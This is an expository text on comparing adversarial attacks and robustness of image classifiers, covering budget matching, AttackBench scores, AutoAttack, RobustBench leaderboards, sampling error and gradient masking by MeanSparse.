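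The test would be more informative if it measured the slope along the gradient itself. The expected slope would then be the full norm of 1.67, and an error of 0.008 would be less than half a percent of it. Even a perfect match would confirm the gradient only within a distance η of the image, so it could not rule out the ripples and imbalanced logits that misdirect an attack further out.

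## How is attack strength compared across attacks and across models?

An evaluator may want to know which of several attacks is strongest on one model, or which of several models is most robust. Attacks on the same model should be compared under the same conditions. When comparing models, however, the same conditions can produce a strong attack on one model and a useless one on another.

### Several attacks on one model

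A fair comparison of attacks uses the same inputs, norm, perturbation bound and computing budget. Attacks do different amounts of work per step, so giving them the same number of steps may not give them the same budget. Cinà and colleagues found that some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack differentiate two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step, while PGD needs one. Restarts, extra target classes and searches for good settings add more passes. A PGD run of 100 steps from each of five starts takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, so an attack with a single start and the same number of passes per step should get 500 steps.

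Backward passes usually take more computation than forward passes, so it helps to report the number of each. This matters most for gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, whose 5,000 queries are all forward passes.

The choice of model can also favour one attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that researchers test most new attacks on the same two or three well-known networks. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best published attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images. An attack can gain that much simply because it suits the network it is tested on.

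### Accuracy over a range of bounds

The ranking of attacks can change with the bound, ε. SDM, for example, lost its lead over APGD at large bounds. Plotting robust accuracy against ε compares attacks across the whole range of bounds. Each curve starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is 0, and a stronger attack gives a lower curve. A rising curve, as seen with some ballot classifiers, means that the attack failed.

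A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, but PGD has to be run at several bounds to find the smallest successful ε for each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong et al., 2020) uses a binary search with only 20 steps per bound for white-box attacks. Cinà and colleagues try ten bounds per image. For the L-infinity norm, they start at one brightness level (1/255), double the bound after each failure and halve it after each success. Once one bound has failed and another has succeeded, they repeatedly test the midpoint between the two.

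Suppose an attack needs at least 5.3 levels to fool the model. It fails at 1, 2 and 4 levels and succeeds at 8. The remaining six trials narrow the gap between 4 and 8 to a sixteenth of a level. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one bound also succeeds at every larger one, which isn't always true.

### AttackBench

*AttackBench* combines budget matching and accuracy curves in five stages:

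1. Assemble a set of models. The published test uses five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some undefended and some trained to be robust.
2. Run each attack on each model within the budget, and record the smallest successful perturbation for each image.
3. Score each attack on each model by comparing its accuracy curve with the best curve that all the attacks together achieve.
4. Average each attack's scores over the models.
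5. Rank the attacks separately for each norm.

The budget is 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. An attack that runs at a fixed perturbation bound gets about 100 steps per bound if it tries ten bounds. The software counts passes with a wrapper around the model, so it doesn't need to change the attack's code. Once an attack has used up its budget, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation found, which corrects for libraries that return only the last one.

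#### The optimality score

For the best curve, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ε_0 be the bound at which this curve reaches zero, ρ the model's clean accuracy, A the area under one attack's curve from 0 to ε_0, and A* the area under the best curve. The attack's score on that model is

score = (ρε_0 − A) / (ρε_0 − A*)

A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best known result on every image, and 0 means that it never succeeded below ε_0.

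Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known adversarial perturbations are 2, 4 and 10 brightness levels. Then ρ is 1, ε_0 is 10 and A* is the average of the distances, 5.33. Another attack needs 3 and 4 levels for the first two images and fails on the third, which counts as 10. Its area is 5.67, so its score is (10 − 5.67)/(10 − 5.33), or 93%.

The score depends heavily on the most robust image, because that image sets ε_0. If the third image had needed 100 levels, the same attack would have scored 99.5% without doing any better. Small differences between high scores can therefore correspond to larger differences at the bound an evaluator cares about. The best curve is only the best found so far, so a score of 1 doesn't prove that an attack found the smallest possible perturbations.

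#### The ranking

The test covered 102 implementations from six libraries and the attacks' original code, mostly with default settings. The paper reports 815 experiments, although its breakdown adds up to 650. The table shows some of the best and worst results for the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10. PDPGD, DeepFool and BB are minimum-norm attacks.

| Attack | Code | Average score | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
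| APGD, targeted | Original | 97.6% | 626 s |
| APGD | Original | 97.5% | 712 s |
| Basic iterative method | Foolbox | 94.6% | 692 s |
| PDPGD | AdvLib | 90.8% | 285 s |
| APGD | ART | 77.5% | 390 s |
| FGSM | Several libraries | 62.9% | 8 s |
| Carlini and Wagner | ART, AdvLib | 62.5% | 2,314 s |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8% | 64 s |
| BB | Foolbox | 32.0% | 139 s |

APGD came first even though its designers built it for a fixed bound, not for finding small perturbations. The best attack varied across the other norms. For the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixel values, σ-zero led with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. For the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2% and APGD led on ImageNet with 98.0%. For the L2 norm, DDN led on both datasets.

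Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its size does not set the step length, and no first-placed attack uses a fixed step size. This is consistent with the argument for APGD's adaptive steps, but the attacks differ in many other ways, so the ranking doesn't show how much either feature contributes.

#### Implementation differences and errors

For the L1 norm, APGD scored 26% in the ART library and 90.9% in the original code. ART runs APGD from five starts by default instead of the original's one, and the extra starts used up the budget before the search reached smaller bounds. ART's version is therefore not necessarily weaker when an evaluator tests a single bound and lets every start finish.

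On ImageNet, the original APGD code did much worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 39.1% compared with 97% for the L-infinity norm, and the L2 results were similar. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy while AdvLib defaults to the DLR loss. If a table lists only "APGD" without naming the implementation, readers could miss a gap of almost 60 points.

Cinà and colleagues claim to have found five programming errors. Their section on implementation pitfalls describes three crashes and one missing feature:

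- The original BB code crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified after initialisation.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- The L0 version of the fast minimum-norm attack in Foolbox crashes during the projection.
- Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch.

A crash is at least visible. The wrong loss or number of starts produces a plausible accuracy and no warning.

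The 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, adds no new experiments. In it, Cinà and colleagues name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks and present an online ranking that they can extend without rerunning old attacks. They also apply the findings to regulation, because the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and a certificate based on a faulty attack would be worthless.

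### One attack on several models

Giving every model the same attack, with the same loss, step size and budget, looks fair but does not make the attack equally strong. Models differ in at least three ways that matter:

- **Logit scale.** One hundred steps with cross-entropy may be a strong attack on one model and have no usable gradient on another with larger logits.
- **Smoothness.** Ten steps may be enough on a smooth loss surface, while a bumpy one may need hundreds of steps and thousands of starts.
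- **Randomness.** A budget of 2,000 passes buys 1,000 steps on a deterministic model, but only 50 on a random model if the attack averages 20 gradients per step.

In the following invented example, two models face 100 steps of PGD with two different losses.

| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 60% | 52% |
| PGD, margin loss | 41% | 50% |

Model A ranks first in robustness under the cross-entropy attack, but model B ranks first under the margin-loss attack. Suppose A's softmax is saturated on 19% of the test images, so the cross-entropy attack never changes them, although a small perturbation would fool the model. Those images account for the whole drop in A's accuracy from 60% under cross-entropy to 41% under the margin loss, so A ranked first under cross-entropy only because the attack failed on them.

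The same thing happened with published models. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. The table shows the five with the highest accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, higher clean accuracy | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral training, second model | 69.62% | 26.93% |
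| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.53% |

The fifth model was the most robust of the 25, and the first had no measurable robustness. All 25 models underwent the same attack with the same settings.

A better comparison runs the strongest available attack on each model, even if the attack settings differ. This can't make a model look weaker than it is, because every counted failure is a real adversarial example. It can still favour a model that attackers have studied less.

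Clean accuracy also affects the comparison. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the model misclassified it before any attack, but attack success rates often leave such images out. If a model classifies 80% of images correctly and an attack fools it on half of those, its robust accuracy is 40%, but the attack's success rate may be reported as 50%.

### The worst case for each input

Combining several attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, gives the tightest estimate of robust accuracy, because an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 8. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, so their average is also 50%. But only images 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the combined estimate is 20%.

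Averaging results over attacks is not justified, because a real attacker can try several and keep whichever works. According to Croce and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting averages instead of the worst case.

Combining attacks helps more when they succeed on different images. Against the model by Carmon and colleagues, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack left 59.54% of images correctly classified, and the full set left 59.53%. Against the second bilateral model, the strongest attack left 29.10% and the full set left 26.93%, so the other attacks fooled a noticeable number of images that the strongest one missed.

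*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the worst case over FGSM, PGD at two step counts, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. It also reports AutoAttack's result. FGSM and the two PGD runs are likely to fail on the same images because all three normally use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so together they add less to the evaluation than one attack of a different kind would.

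Randomized models need a different rule, because a single error may be due to chance. For each image, Croce and Hein use the attack that does best on average over five runs.

Worst-case accuracy over all known attacks is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attacks can all miss the same adversarial example. A k-Winners-Take-All model had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

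For a few models, a formal proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's test kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved at least 93.32%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. APGD with cross-entropy alone left accuracy at 95.32%. Such proofs exist mainly for networks trained in ways that made them easy to verify, so they don't show how close AutoAttack comes to the true value on other models.

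### Sampling error

A test on a limited number of images has sampling error even if the attack is perfect. For a robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so for a result of 50% on 1,000 images it runs from about 47% to 53%.

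Comparisons on the same images are more precise than comparisons on separate sets, because images with the same outcome in both tests don't affect the difference in success rate. Let n be the number of images, b the number that only the first attack fools, and c the number that only the second fools. When the difference is small, its standard error is about √(b + c) / n.

Suppose two attacks are run on one model with the same 1,000 images, and 30 images are fooled only by the first attack and 10 only by the second. The first attack is 2 points stronger, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so the difference is probably real. If each attack were run on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Two models attacked the same way usually disagree on more images than two attacks on one model. If an attack fools only model A on 120 images and only model B on 100,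 the difference is again 2 points, but the standard error is 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Using more test images reduces only this kind of error. In the invented example, a million test images would have given very precise estimates under cross-entropy, but the ranking would still have been wrong.

### AutoAttack's test of published defences

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, with the same settings for all deterministic models. They used the original models where possible and otherwise retrained them with the original authors' code. Among the 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 and more than 30 points below it for eight. Seven of the nine results for randomised models also fell by more than 10 points.

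The single exception was 0.03 points higher than its published figure. The original evaluation had run PGD for 200 steps from each of 180 starts. This is 36,000 steps per image, compared with AutoAttack's 1,900 gradient steps.

The parts of AutoAttack contributed unequally:

| Attack | Models on which it beat the published evaluation | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
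| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Square Attack beat the published evaluation on all nine MNIST models, although it was rarely the strongest attack elsewhere. An evaluator who judged it only on CIFAR-10 might have left it out.

Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, so sampling error could explain a few of the smaller drops, but not those of 10 points or more. Several defences that had claimed record robustness were clearly weaker than the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.04% accuracy.

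### RobustBench

RobustBench turned this test into a permanent leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The model gives the same output every time for the same input.
- The model does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

The organisers argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the model's weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack. Without the weights, an entry can appear temporarily as unverified.

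RobustBench's main bounds, both in the L-infinity norm, are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each entry lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, and the second figure determines its rank. A warning flag appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 of 10,000 images.

In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 included these entries:

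| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | No |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | No |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% | No |
| 4 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% | No |
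| 7 | Peng and colleagues with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | No |
| 16 | Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | Yes |
| 94 | k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | Yes |

The leading model used 300 million synthetic images in training. The best score in 2021 was 66.56%, so the record rose by about seven points in five years. None of the listed publications is later than 2024, so the list may be missing newer models.

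MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network, replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which makes the derivative zero there. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the accuracy of Bartoldson's and Peng's networks by 1.6 and 1.0 points. When evaluators ran APGD with a substitute derivative (BPDA), both networks scored lower with MeanSparse than without it. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, MeanSparse also raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 42.67% to 44.78%, but its accuracy under the adapted attack was only 42.25%. The apparent gains came from a failure of the standard attack, which the flag missed on all three networks.

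The first two CIFAR-10 entries differ by 0.61 points, which is about one standard error if we treat their scores as coming from separate samples of 10,000 images. The standard error of a paired comparison is probably smaller, since the two networks are almost the same. The order of the top two entries is therefore less certain than the loss of MeanSparse's advantage.

For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies between 26% and 64% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with clean accuracies between 50% and 84%. The 64% may not be the current record, because *VanillaBench* omits some of the strongest models for CIFAR-10. Its highest robust accuracy there is also 64%, almost ten points below the RobustBench leader.

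### Standard attacks or adaptive ones?

A standard attack gives every model the same test, leaves the defence's designers no settings to choose and lets anyone repeat the result. An adaptive attack uses what the evaluator knows about one model, as BPDA did for MeanSparse. Adaptive evaluations are "very time-consuming" and "cannot be standardized", according to the RobustBench FAQ. Their results also depend on the attacker's skill and effort, so one model may appear more robust than another only because its attacker was less skilled or made less effort. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders, and Croce and colleagues report that too few arrived to keep it up to date.

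The main argument for adaptive attacks is that a new defence can make a fixed attack fail in a way the attack's designers never considered. Croce and colleagues recount that in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences with new adaptive attacks, even though the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks. This supports attacking each defence carefully, but it also shows that an evaluation described as adaptive can still be weak.

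Croce and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same work. They saw that many of the broken defences shared a few features, and wrote the three entry rules to exclude defences with those features. The rules make AutoAttack more reliable by narrowing the range of defences it has to test. They would exclude the randomised denoising front ends that defeated AutoAttack, for example, but also any random defence that really works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist.

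Researchers can also overfit a defence to a fixed attack. If they try many versions and publish the one with the best AutoAttack score, they may, even unintentionally, select for models that resist AutoAttack in particular. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly to prevent this.

The leaderboard offers some evidence for both positions. Only four of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries have a best known accuracy more than half a point below AutoAttack's result, so AutoAttack seems accurate for most models that meet the rules. But the two figures may match only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. Three of the four exceptions are among the top 16 entries, where an overestimate benefits a new defence most. The neural ODE model would rank fifth instead of sixteenth by AutoAttack's figures alone.

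*Auto-ART* (2026) tries to automate part of the adaptive evaluator's job by checking a model for masking before running the main attacks. It uses a threshold of 0.1 for the first-order stationary condition and 0.15 for the gap between white-box and black-box results. A single threshold for the stationary condition is doubtful because the condition's value depends on the scale of the logits. The tests in *Auto-ART* use ten RobustBench models, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. These models have already met rules meant to exclude masked gradients, so they are a weak test of a masking check. Models with MeanSparse would be a harder test because RobustBench's own flag did not detect their overestimates.
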